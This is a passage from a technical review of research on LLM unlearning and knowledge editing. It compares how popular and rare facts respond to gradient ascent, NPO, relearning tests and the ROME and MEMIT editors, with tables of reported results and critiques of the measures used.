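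In the pretrained model, the ROUGE-L score on popular facts rose after unlearning, so these facts seemed highly resistant to it. Gradient difference and NPO produced almost the same rise. In the fine-tuned model, scores fell further on popular facts than on rare ones under all three methods, and unlearning popular facts also caused a greater loss of retained knowledge.

Whether popular facts are "harder to remove" therefore depends on what the phrase means. The same settings removed less of the popular facts than of the rare ones in the pretrained LLaMA, but not in the fine-tuned one. Removing popular facts did more damage than removing rare ones in the fine-tuned LLaMA, while the pretrained model lost more retained knowledge when it unlearned rare facts.

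Unlike in UNLamb, more forgetting doesn't fully explain the extra damage to the fine-tuned model. With NPO, rare and popular facts fell by almost the same amount, 0.56 and 0.57, but the retain score fell by 0.05 when rare facts were removed and 0.14 when popular ones were. This is probably the best evidence in either paper that removing popular facts does more damage. The effect may not extend beyond cities, though. When Borisiuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 facts from a range of subjects, the fine-tuned model again forgot popular facts further, but its retain score was about the same after removing popular facts (0.736 with gradient ascent) as after removing rare ones (0.729).

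The reversal after fine-tuning doesn't seem to depend on using LoRA for the fine-tuning. Borisiuk and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by adjusting all its weights, then unlearned with LoRA. At the learning rate used in the table, gradient ascent lowered the score for popular facts from 0.998 to 0.439 and for rare facts only from 0.994 to 0.991. Gradient difference and NPO barely changed the rare facts' scores at that rate, but when they doubled the rate, popular facts again ended up with lower scores under every method.

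The reversal does not hold for every method. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten. In the fine-tuned LLaMA, it reduced the score on popular facts only from 0.935 to 0.865, but the score on rare facts from 0.987 to 0.648. The paper treats this as the same asymmetry it found with the other methods, although the direction is opposite.

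The Gemma results include more exceptions. In the pretrained version, gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts from 0.698 to 0.032, but on rare facts only from 0.515 to 0.267. The retain score collapsed in both cases. In the fine-tuned version, gradient ascent erased the popular facts completely, while gradient difference and NPO left them almost intact and reduced the score on rare facts to about 0.3.

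### Did unlearning improve the model's answers?

After unlearning, the pretrained LLaMA's ROUGE-L on popular facts rose from 0.766 to 0.918, but judged accuracy fell from 0.915 to 0.804, and the judge's rating of how natural the answers sounded fell from 0.899 to 0.742. The judge's scores suggest that ROUGE-L rose because the format of the answers changed. This is a better explanation than the one Borisiuk and colleagues suggest, that the model treated unlearning as further fine-tuning on familiar knowledge, because every gradient ascent update makes the correct answer less likely.

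If unlearning made the answers longer and less focused, ROUGE-L could rise even as the model became less accurate. For example, if the reference answer is "High Court of Australia", a model that answers "the High Court" supplies only two of the four words, but a sensible judge would accept the answer. A model that lists the High Court of Australia along with two other courts supplies all four words, but the judge might well mark it wrong. Gradient ascent could lengthen the answers directly if the training answers ended with a stop marker, because it would make that marker less likely too.

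Other results fit this explanation. In the pretrained Gemma, NPO on rare facts raised the retain score from 0.445 to 0.643. NPO as the paper defines it has no retain term, so it didn't train the model on the retained facts. The model more likely began to answer in a form that scores higher on ROUGE-L, though judged accuracy also rose a little. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model's recall of old facts can rise at first without any change in how it ranks the correct answer against the alternatives.

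In the pretrained LLaMA, gradient ascent worsened the correct token's average rank slightly for popular facts, from 34th to 42nd, and much more for rare facts, from 9th to 230th. However, neither these ranks nor the judge's scores are fully reliable. The fine-tuned model ranked the correct token for rare facts 111th on average, even though it recited those answers almost perfectly, and the judge rejected 23 percent of them. Asking the model to choose among several candidate cities, as the Hubble experiments did with personal details, would be a better check because the format of the answer couldn't affect the result.

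If the judge is roughly right, the pretrained LLaMA lost fewer popular facts than rare ones, but it did not relearn the popular ones. Accuracy fell by 0.11 for popular facts and 0.22 for rare ones. This agrees with Krishnan and colleagues' results on OLMo and with the gradient argument, since the model probably started out more confident about the popular facts.

### Why popular facts might fall further

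Fine-tuning brings rare and popular facts to similar starting scores, so it should remove much of the difference in their initial gradients. The gradient argument then predicts that both groups' scores will fall at about the same rate, but the scores for popular facts fell faster in the fine-tuned LLaMA models under gradient ascent and NPO.

A possible reason is that popular facts are more connected to one another. If many questions in the forget set have the answer "France", each update that makes "France" less likely after one question may also make it less likely after the others. Unlearning one fact would then help unlearn others in the forget set, but it would also cause some forgetting in the retain set. Rare facts with unrelated answers would not affect one another in this way.

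*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned models on changed facts. It calls a fact popular when many other facts refer to its answer. Updating popular facts caused errors in a wider range of other facts, and unchanged popular facts were also more likely to become wrong. However, this experiment tested updating rather than unlearning. Neither UNLamb nor DUET tested whether shared answers caused the faster forgetting. An experiment could test this by giving the rare and popular forget sets the same number of repeated answers.

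This would mean that removing a phone number does less damage to other facts, since almost none of them have the same answer. But the number might also take longer to remove, because neighbouring facts wouldn't help.

The faster fall may also be superficial. UNLamb and DUET mainly test the questions that the unlearning method trained on. Krishnan and colleagues found that frequent facts survived better than rare ones in other contexts, even when the answers to the trained questions had disappeared equally for both. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that popular and niche subjects leak in different ways through indirect questions.

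### How well page views track the training data

All of this assumes that Wikipedia popularity is related to how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked this against the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data behind the OLMo 3 models. For each of five types of entity (people, locations, organizations, works of art and products), they drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata and counted how often each one's names and aliases appeared in the data. They then kept the 200 entities of each type with the highest counts and the 200 with the lowest.

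They then compared the counts with page views using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are. A value of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Entities | All types, average | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest 200 together | 0.755 | 0.820 |
| Highest 200 | 0.408 | 0.557 |
| Lowest 200 | 0.101 | 0.003 |

Much of the overall correlation, which Mozafari and colleagues call strong, comes from how the entities were selected. Ranking every entity from the top 200 above every entity from the bottom 200, with a random order inside each group, would already give a correlation of 0.75. Page views distinguish very well-known entities from obscure ones well, but among obscure people they provide almost no information about who appears more often in the training data.

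A low correlation is partly to be expected among the lowest 200 because their counts probably cover a narrow range. But the models' answers also reflected differences that page views did not. The experimenters asked the two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and turned the answers into rankings. These rankings had a correlation with the counts of 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger one, though the correlation was only about 0.14 for obscure people.

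Another check compares page views with the models' own familiarity instead of with the training data. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probability that 22 models gave to entity names. Its correlation with page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views can be a considerably better proxy for one model than for another. This variation might contribute to the differences between LLaMA and Gemma.

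UNLamb and DUET compare facts from the top and bottom of the popularity ranking, and page views are best suited to this kind of comparison. The rare and popular groups very likely differ in average frequency. Proxies such as page views are much less suitable for deciding which of two rare facts is rarer, or for finding facts that appear only once or twice.

They also measure the popularity of subjects rather than facts. The UNLamb paper gives the atomic number of hassium as an example of a rare fact. Few people may read the Wikipedia article on hassium, but complete periodic tables list its atomic number, and they appear all over the web. DUET's score has a different weakness, because it includes the popularity of the answer. It rates "What is the country of Cayenne?" higher than "What is the capital of Poland?", presumably because the answer to the first is France. By this measure, the country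 of an obscure French village could count as a fairly popular fact.

Borisiuk and colleagues checked DUET's scores by having a larger LLaMA model rate the prominence of each fact. They describe the two measures as strongly correlated, at 82 percent for cities. But according to a caption in the appendix, 82 percent is the share of the 482 facts that stayed the same between two versions of the forget set. It isn't a correlation coefficient, and it doesn't measure anything about the training data.

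For private facts, the problem is more basic. Most private people have no Wikipedia article and so no page views at all.

### Adjusting the pressure item by item

Popular facts don't always resist unlearning, so developers can't simply apply stronger unlearning to them. That would have helped in Gemma, but in the fine-tuned LLaMA it would have sped up the loss of the facts the model was already forgetting fastest. The UNLamb paper recommends choosing the method by popularity, but its recommendations change with the size of the forget set. For 10 percent sets, it suggests gradient ascent for rare facts and NPO for popular ones. For 15 percent sets, it suggests gradient difference for rare facts and gradient ascent for popular ones.

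A safer approach is to measure how much of each item the model still retains and adjust the unlearning pressure to match. SimNPO, the method from Fan and colleagues, does this to some extent by reducing the pressure on an answer as its probability falls. The difficulty score from *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* also comes from the model, so it needs no outside measure of popularity.

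Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, go further in image classification by estimating where the forgetting of each item should stop. A model that never saw a particular photo of a cat will often still recognize the cat, so unlearning the photo shouldn't drive the probability of "cat" to zero. FaLW therefore compares the photo with other cat photos that the model never trained on. If the model gives the right label of image *i* the probability $p_i$, and the probabilities for unseen images of the same class have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the image's weight in the forget loss is

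$$w_i = 1 + \text{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh(|z_i|)^{1/B}, \qquad z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose for now that *B* = 1 and that unseen cat photos have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A forget-set photo with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.96, so the method pushes almost twice as hard as usual. If the probability falls to 0.3, the weight drops to 0.24 and the pressure largely stops. At 0.5 the weight is still 1, so the method doesn't stop at the target by itself and relies partly on the retain loss to hold the photo there.

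The factor *B* makes the weights react more sharply for classes with few images in the forget set:

$$B = \left(\frac{N_f}{C\,N_{f,k}}\right)^{\tau}$$

Here $N_f$ is the number of images in the forget set, $N_{f,k}$ is the number of those images in class *k*, *C* is the number of classes, and *τ* is a setting. Suppose the forget set has 10,000 images from 100 classes and *τ* is 0.5. For an image one standard deviation below the target, the weight is about 0.08 if its class has 10 images in the forget set and 0.58 if its class has 1,000.

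Yu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and removed 30 percent of the training data. They compared each unlearned model with a retrained one and averaged the gap over four scores. Across seven forget sets, from evenly balanced to extremely uneven, the average gap was 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points for FaLW and 1.2 to 2.3 points for SalUn, an earlier method. FaLW still forgot too much in the smallest classes. With the most uneven forget set, its accuracy on those classes was 13 points lower than the retrained model's, compared with 19 points lower without the factor *B*.

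Yu and colleagues call their problem "long-tailed unlearning", but the tail consists of classes with few images in the forget set, not classes that are rare in the training data. Every class in CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images. When only a few images of a class are in the forget set, most of the others stay in the retain set, so a retrained model can still recognize the class. Forgetting those few images is more like removing one of many web pages about the capital of France than removing the only page that lists a phone number.

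A target based on unseen items could still work well for private facts. The biographies that Hubble's developers held back from training would provide a target for the ones they inserted. For a phone number, a developer could use random numbers in the same format, which would put the target close to chance. The target would be higher for a person's nationality, which a model can often guess from the name. This wouldn't work for the capital of France, because a large model has probably seen every country's capital, leaving no unseen ones for comparison.

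## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Most of the experiments so far tested unlearning with questions close to the ones the model was trained to forget. A wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence that the model has lost the fact. The model may still give the right answer when the question is worded differently, and Krishnan and colleagues found that it may still recognize an answer it no longer generates.

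In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without unrelated worked examples, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. Compared with using a single wording, this raised the measured share of facts that unlearned models still knew by up to 43 percentage points. It also raised the original model's score by 31 points, so much of the difference comes from how unreliable one question is for any model.

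A model can recall a common fact from many prompts, so if it fails on one after unlearning, it may still succeed on others. It may recall a rare fact from only a few prompts, so each failure is probably stronger evidence that the fact is gone, but only if the prompt worked before unlearning. Hubble's models, for example, could never produce a random identifier from a name alone, so failing on that prompt after unlearning would not show that the identifier was gone.

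### Leaving out the name

*ShadowBench* tests whether a model can link two facts about a person without seeing the person's name. In one example, the model reads that "the subject" founded the spaceflight company Blue Origin in 2000, and must pick which of four other statements is about the same person. The right answer is that the subject founded Amazon. The wrong answers describe other people of the same gender, field, generation and level of popularity.

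The people are technologists, tennis players and actors. The benchmark measures their popularity by Wikipedia page views, references and article length, and includes only the most and least popular 10 percent in each field. As a control, it also includes the same questions with the name put back in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three fields. Random guessing would get 25 percent right.

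| Model | Popular, named | Popular, unnamed | Little-known, named | Little-known, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63 | 49 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 92 | 84 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 74 |

Removing the name lowered the two small models' scores mainly on popular people and the two large commercial models' scores mainly on little-known people. The largest drop for either commercial model was GPT-5.4's on little-known actors, from 78 to 57 percent. The small models stored too little about little-known people for the name to help much. The large models stored many facts about them but probably often couldn't identify the person from a description.

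### What remains after unlearning

The main unlearning experiment in *ShadowBench* targeted knowledge about Elon Musk. It tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly before unlearning, so accuracy started at 100 percent. After gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, Qwen3-8B still answered 58 to 69 percent correctly. It also wrote Musk's name in its reasoning, the text it produces before answering, for at least 89 percent of the questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 35 to 40 percent, but unlearning had damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on questions about other people also fell, to between 37 and 52 percent.

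A further experiment used NPO on Qwen3-8B to remove people from both popularity groups in each field:

| Field | Popular, correct | Popular, named in reasoning | Little-known, correct | Little-known, named in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

The model named the popular people it had supposedly unlearned at least 74 percent of the time. It never named the little-known ones, but it still chose the right statement about them 60 to 90 percent of the time.

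A developer who searched the model's output for forgotten names would therefore catch most of the leaks about popular people and none about little-known ones. If the model links a description of a woman to her employer without writing her name, the search will miss the leak. *ShadowBench* describes this kind of leak as the more serious privacy risk. Someone who already knows whom the description fits doesn't need the model to name her.

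### Does the model still know the person?

The zeros are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model named these people before unlearning, and *ShadowBench* gives that figure only for Musk. It included only Musk questions that the model solved by identifying him, so the rate started at 100 percent. If the same rule applied to little-known people, unlearning stopped the model from naming them but left most of its answers intact. If it didn't, the model may never have named them. *ShadowBench* attributes the zeros to the model knowing too little about such people to bring up their names, which suggests the second possibility.

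In that case, lucky guesses also affect the result. Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 41 to 57 percent of the unnamed questions about little-known people, depending on the field. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, a quarter to a half of those correct answers were lucky. Selecting only the questions it got right keeps these lucky guesses, and whatever led to the right option before unlearning may do so again afterward.

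The samples may also be very small. The whole benchmark has only about 8 to 11 questions per little-known person, and *ShadowBench* doesn't report how many questions each percentage is based on, so a score of 60 percent could mean six out of ten.

Even a reliable score well above 25 percent wouldn't prove that the model retains knowledge of the person. The wrong options match the subject's gender and generation, but not necessarily their nationality or speciality. If the description mentions a tournament in Chile, a statement about the Chilean national team is a sensible choice whoever the subject is. A control could be a model never trained on text about the person, or a set of questions about invented people. Without such a control, the scores for little-known people could reflect retained knowledge, general association or both.

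In a small experiment, Qwen3-8B answered a set of 50 questions correctly when it was free to name the subject, but got only 63 percent of them right when told not to mention the name in its reasoning, so writing the name evidently helps. The model could have reached 63 percent by silently identifying the person, but that score is also within the range of its scores for little-known people, whom it never named.

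The evidence that knowledge about popular people leaks is stronger, because a name in the model's reasoning directly shows that it linked the description to the person. But the direct questions don't clearly show that the model had forgotten Musk. After NPO, its ROUGE score fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on questions about him, but it fell nearly as much, from 0.27 to 0.10, on questions about people it was supposed to remember. The popularity groups are also only a proxy for frequency, and everyone in the "little-known" group has a Wikipedia article of at least 15 sentences.

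*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that with five unlearning methods, forgotten knowledge was often easier to recover through indirect questions that require several facts than through direct ones.

Whether well-connected facts leak more seems to depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) scored prompts about Harry Potter and US senators by how many well-connected names they contained. Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts drew out more correct facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's method, the correlations were weaker but still positive. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they were negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. This resembles the DUET result, where gradient ascent removed popular facts faster than rare ones from the fine-tuned LLaMA. However, the score is based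 on the prompt, not the training data, and extra names can also give the model clues.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on most of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't imply one another, so the fine-tuning shouldn't teach the model the held-out answers. If those answers return anyway, unlearning had hidden them without removing them. The measure is

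$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers. For the birth years of invented people, which the model had learned in fine-tuning, the recovery rate was also high with RMU but below 35 percent with the other two methods. The original model knew almost all the birth years, so with those two methods the retrained model answered at most about 35 percent of the four-option questions correctly. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31 percent after the same retraining, so retraining brought back very little of the knowledge in those two cases.

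The result for birth years may be fragile. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and with that version the forgotten answers did come back.

The facts in Deeb and Roger's four datasets probably differ in how often they appear in training data, although nobody has counted. One dataset covers major twentieth-century events that many documents mention, such as Juan Carlos becoming king of Spain in 1975. Another covers exam knowledge from MMLU. The third, a filtered version of the WMDP benchmark, covers more specialised biology and cybersecurity. The fourth contains invented birth years, which appear only in the fine-tuning data.

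Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on all four in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. The table compares each model's original accuracy with its average accuracy after unlearning and retraining, using five standard methods (four for Zephyr's birth years).

| Facts | LLaMA 8B, original | LLaMA 8B, retrained | Zephyr 7B, original | Zephyr 7B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major events | 63% | 64% | 56% | 58% |
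| MMLU | 55% | 51% | 55% | 48% |
| Filtered WMDP | 66% | 61% | 59% | 53% |
| Invented birth years | 99% | 82% | 96% | 51% |

Accuracy returned completely on major events and least on birth years, as expected if common facts are harder to remove. But the specialised WMDP facts came back about as fully as the exam knowledge, which doesn't fit a simple effect of frequency. The model also learned the birth years at a different time from the other facts, the same problem that affected the rare facts in UNLamb.

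The facts also came back much more in LLaMA than Deeb and Roger had found. Weak unlearning is part of the explanation, because gradient difference and training on wrong answers had only reduced accuracy to 65 and 62 percent. However, pure gradient ascent reduced it to 24 percent, and retraining restored it to 87 percent. The stage at which a model learns a fact therefore doesn't determine whether the fact will return.

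### When answers return, and when they don't

Correct answers after retraining don't always mean that the model kept the knowledge through unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, took a model released before TOFU existed and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly even though it had never seen the answers, evidently because the questions contained patterns that helped it guess. Retraining tests therefore need a control model that never learned the facts, like the one Deeb and Roger used for birth years. Such a model is seldom available for facts from pretraining.

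The format of the retraining text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining on sentences about other people restored forgotten answers when the format was the same, but retraining on sentences about the same people in a different format didn't. If this holds for private data, a developer checking whether a contact listing is gone should retrain on harmless listings in the same format as well as on other text about the person.

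Newer unlearning methods do much better on retraining tests. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the failures of older ones by looking at directions in the model's internal representations. Some directions vary a lot across the forget set and are shared by many facts, while others vary little and are more specific to individual items. Standard unlearning mostly changes the shared ones. In their simplified theory, retraining reverses this share of the change along direction *k*:

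$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a shared direction, retraining reverses 95 percent of the change along it, but only 3 percent of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method concentrates unlearning on the low-variance directions. Combined with two existing techniques, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on major events from 68 to 26 percent, and retraining raised it only to 31 percent. After plain RMU, retraining brought accuracy back to 64 percent. The results on WMDP were similar, and the method barely reduced general knowledge.

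It is less clear that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts would then not uncover the others. A method that avoids shared directions might hide facts in a similar way. A low score after retraining therefore rules out only the kind of hiding that many facts share.

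Singh and colleagues also report little recovery with a method that uses a bounded loss to train the model to answer "No idea." They tested it on facts they call less prominent, on topics including the Salem witch trials and the *Challenger* disaster. After unlearning and then fine-tuning on unrelated data, the model got 3 percent of the facts right, compared with 51 percent for gradient difference. These topics are less famous than Harry Potter, but they are not rare.

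Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that the fresh model relearned forgotten skills in Korean and arithmetic much more slowly. Those are broad abilities, so the result may not carry over to single facts. Predicting which facts will return is even harder. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites work in which an internal measure predicted recovery across models but didn't reliably identify which individual facts would recover.

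All such tests are hard to apply when a developer removes just one phone number, because there are no other forgotten numbers to retrain on. These studies also don't sort their facts by how often they were repeated. Experimenters could fill this gap by retraining the unlearned model on half of Hubble's 16-copy biographies and half of its 256-copy biographies, then comparing how well it recalls the remaining half of each group. Testing the model on biographies that Hubble's developers never inserted would show how many answers the retraining itself had taught.

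## Editing common and uncommon facts

Developers sometimes edit a fact instead of removing it, for example because it is out of date. Findings differ on which facts are harder to edit. A study on biomedicine found that editing worked slightly less well on rare facts, while one on general knowledge found that it worked less well on popular ones. Much of this difference probably arises because the biomedical edits inserted true answers, while the general-knowledge edits replaced true answers with false ones.

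### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

ROME and its successor MEMIT are "locate-and-edit" methods, which change weights in the part of the model that seems to recall the fact. To find that part, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. The second added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The third kept the noise but restored the internal state from the first run at a single token and layer. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points. Most of this effect came from the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately.

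ROME treats a weight matrix *W* in one middle layer's MLP as a store of keys and values. The vector that enters the matrix is the key, which identifies the subject. The vector that comes out is the value, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, $k_*$. ROME puts the name after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter the matrix at the name's last token.
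2. Find a new value, $v_*$, that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible.

The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

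where *C* summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. In words, ROME takes the difference between the new value and the old one and adds it to the matrix in a form that responds mainly to the subject's key. The output for $k_*$ becomes exactly $v_*$. For another subject with key *k*, the output changes by the same difference multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

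If this ratio is 0.1, the other subject's value moves a tenth as far as the edited one.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between the new values and the old ones. The update for one layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives it, is

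$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^\top (C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of *K* and *M* are the keys and new values of all the edits. With a single edit, this moves the value only a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of the way, where $s = k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*$. If *s* is 4, the value moves 80 percent of the way. Both methods also work in one direction only, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

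Researchers usually report three scores. Edit success, also known as reliability or efficacy, is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generality is how often the edit carries over to paraphrases of that prompt and, in harder tests, to questions that depend on the new fact. Locality is how often the model keeps answers that should not change. On CounterFact, ROME scored 100 percent for success and 96.4 percent for generality in GPT-2 XL, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 percent. But these scores depend only on which of two answers, old or new, is more probable, and the model might write something else.

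### Where frequency could matter

These formulas don't include a repetition count, but *C* comes close to being one. The more often a subject's key occurs in the Wikipedia sample, the less its value changes when another subject is edited. Collateral damage should therefore fall mostly on subjects that are rare in Wikipedia, including private people. Frequency can also weaken an edit, because when the edited subject is common in the sample, *s* is smaller and MEMIT changes the subject's value less in each layer.

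The estimate of the key may be less accurate for rare subjects. A model has seen a famous name in many contexts and may represent it similarly each time. Its representation of an obscure name may depend more on the surrounding words, or resemble that of other people with the same surname. Averaging over 50 random texts could then produce a key that doesn't match the intended person or that matches someone else.

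Popular facts pose other problems. The new value has to make the new answer more likely than the old one only on the prompts used to find that value, and a model that has learned a fact well may still produce the old answer by other routes. Famous subjects also have more linked facts. ROME's key identifies the subject but not the particular fact, so changing Paris's country alters the vector that also carries information about its population and river.

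### Inserting rare biomedical facts

For *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) collected about 102,000 facts from SNOMED CT, a database of clinical terms. For each fact, they counted how many of 37 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers, mentioned both the subject and the answer. They called a fact long-tail if fewer than ten abstracts mentioned both. Of the 28,375 facts in the test set, 22,952 were long-tail, and only 210 had counts of 1,000 or more.

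The experiments covered two models trained mainly on PubMed, BioGPT-Large and BioMedLM, and four general ones, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5. The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, MEND (which trains a second network to compute the weight changes) and IKE (which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged). The table gives percentages for edit success and then generality, by the number of abstracts.

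| Editor | Under 10 | 10 to 99 | 100 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 / 68.4 | 98.1 / 70.1 | 98.6 / 72.5 | 98.7 / 72.5 |
| MEMIT | 86.2 / 47.4 | 89.2 / 48.2 | 89.0 / 51.5 | 89.9 / 50.0 |
| MEND | 91.3 / 46.8 | 88.9 / 47.8 | 88.9 / 48.8 | 91.0 / 49.9 |
| IKE | 83.9 / 43.7 | 84.5 / 45.1 | 85.9 / 46.7 | 85.9 / 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5 / 40.4 | 33.4 / 40.8 | 33.9 / 44.6 | 34.8 / 44.6 |

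Frequency made little difference to edit success, except perhaps with MEMIT, and almost none to locality. Generality was about 3 to 5 points lower for the rarest facts than for the most common ones. The last column covers only 210 facts, so its scores are uncertain by several points, but the column before it covers 1,103 facts and shows a similar gap.

The gap was largest for IKE, which doesn't change any weights, so a flaw in the weight update can't fully explain it. The models' prior knowledge probably matters more. Before editing, BioMedLM's accuracy was 23 percent lower, in relative terms, on the rarest facts than on the most common ones. ROME raised accuracy on the rarest facts by about 52 percent, but it was still 16 percent lower than on the most common ones. The edits inserted true answers, so they needed to change less when the model already leaned towards the right answer, which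 it did more often for common facts.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish between modifying a fact that a model has already stored and injecting one that it hasn't. By this definition, many of the edits to rare biomedical facts were injections. These edits are useful evidence about teaching a model an obscure fact, but not about correcting one it has memorized.

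Many of the questions about rare facts were also harder to grade, because 90.4 percent of the facts in the rarest group had several correct answers. Hypertension, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease, but a model that answers "stroke" is marked wrong if the expected answer is "heart disease". Before editing, frequency had almost no effect on accuracy for questions with one correct answer. Among the rarest facts, BioMedLM's accuracy before editing with ROME was 42 percent higher on questions with one correct answer than on questions with several. After editing, it was 16 percent higher.

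Much of the apparent effect of rarity may therefore come from question type. A question about a date of birth has only one correct answer, so rarity alone might not make that fact hard to edit. But some of the single-answer questions ask where in the body a disease occurs, which a model can sometimes work out from the disease's name, whereas it can't work out a date of birth from a person's name.

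### Overwriting popular facts

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested the opposite kind of edit. They used ROME and MEMIT to insert false answers from CounterFact, and sorted the facts by three measures of popularity:

- the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page
- the number of links the subject has in Wikidata
- the number of two-step paths between the subject and the answer in Wikidata, which Ma and colleagues call co-occurrence, although it doesn't count documents

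Edit success stayed high and fell only slightly as facts became more popular, whether popularity was measured by page views, links or paths. Success on paraphrases fell much more. For the most popular facts, ROME's paraphrase score was about 14 points below its average by page views, 21 points by links and 9 points by paths. The gaps for MEMIT were 11, 13 and 7 points.

Edits to popular facts were less likely to survive rewording. For ROME, the gap was largest when popularity was measured by number of links, which fits the idea that connections to other facts matter as well as frequency. Famous subjects tend to have both more links and more mentions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

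The evidence also doesn't fully separate popularity from prior knowledge. Before any editing, Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 32 percent of the CounterFact prompts correctly, or 57 percent with instructions and worked examples. In zsRE, 43 percent of the original answers were no more probable than their replacements. When a model never knew the original answer, there is nothing to overwrite, so tests that include many such facts make editing look easier than it is. Less popular facts are more likely to be unknown, but the correlations are weak, at about 0.1 to 0.3 for most types of fact, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole trend.

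The result suggests that a phone number a model can recite is not much like the "unpopular" facts in this test. Few documents contain the number, but the model's original answer is strong, as it is for a popular fact. Correcting the number could be as hard as correcting a famous fact, or it could be easier because fewer linked facts lead back to the old number.

Old answers can return even after a successful edit. Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to make 50 separate edits and had GPT-4 chat with each edited model about related topics. In 38 percent of the conversations, the model went back to the original answer. One edit changed the author of *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, the model contradicted itself about who wrote the book. Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppresses old answers without erasing them. Overwriting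 a private phone number with a false one might therefore leave the real number recoverable.

### Rare words that bring the old answer back

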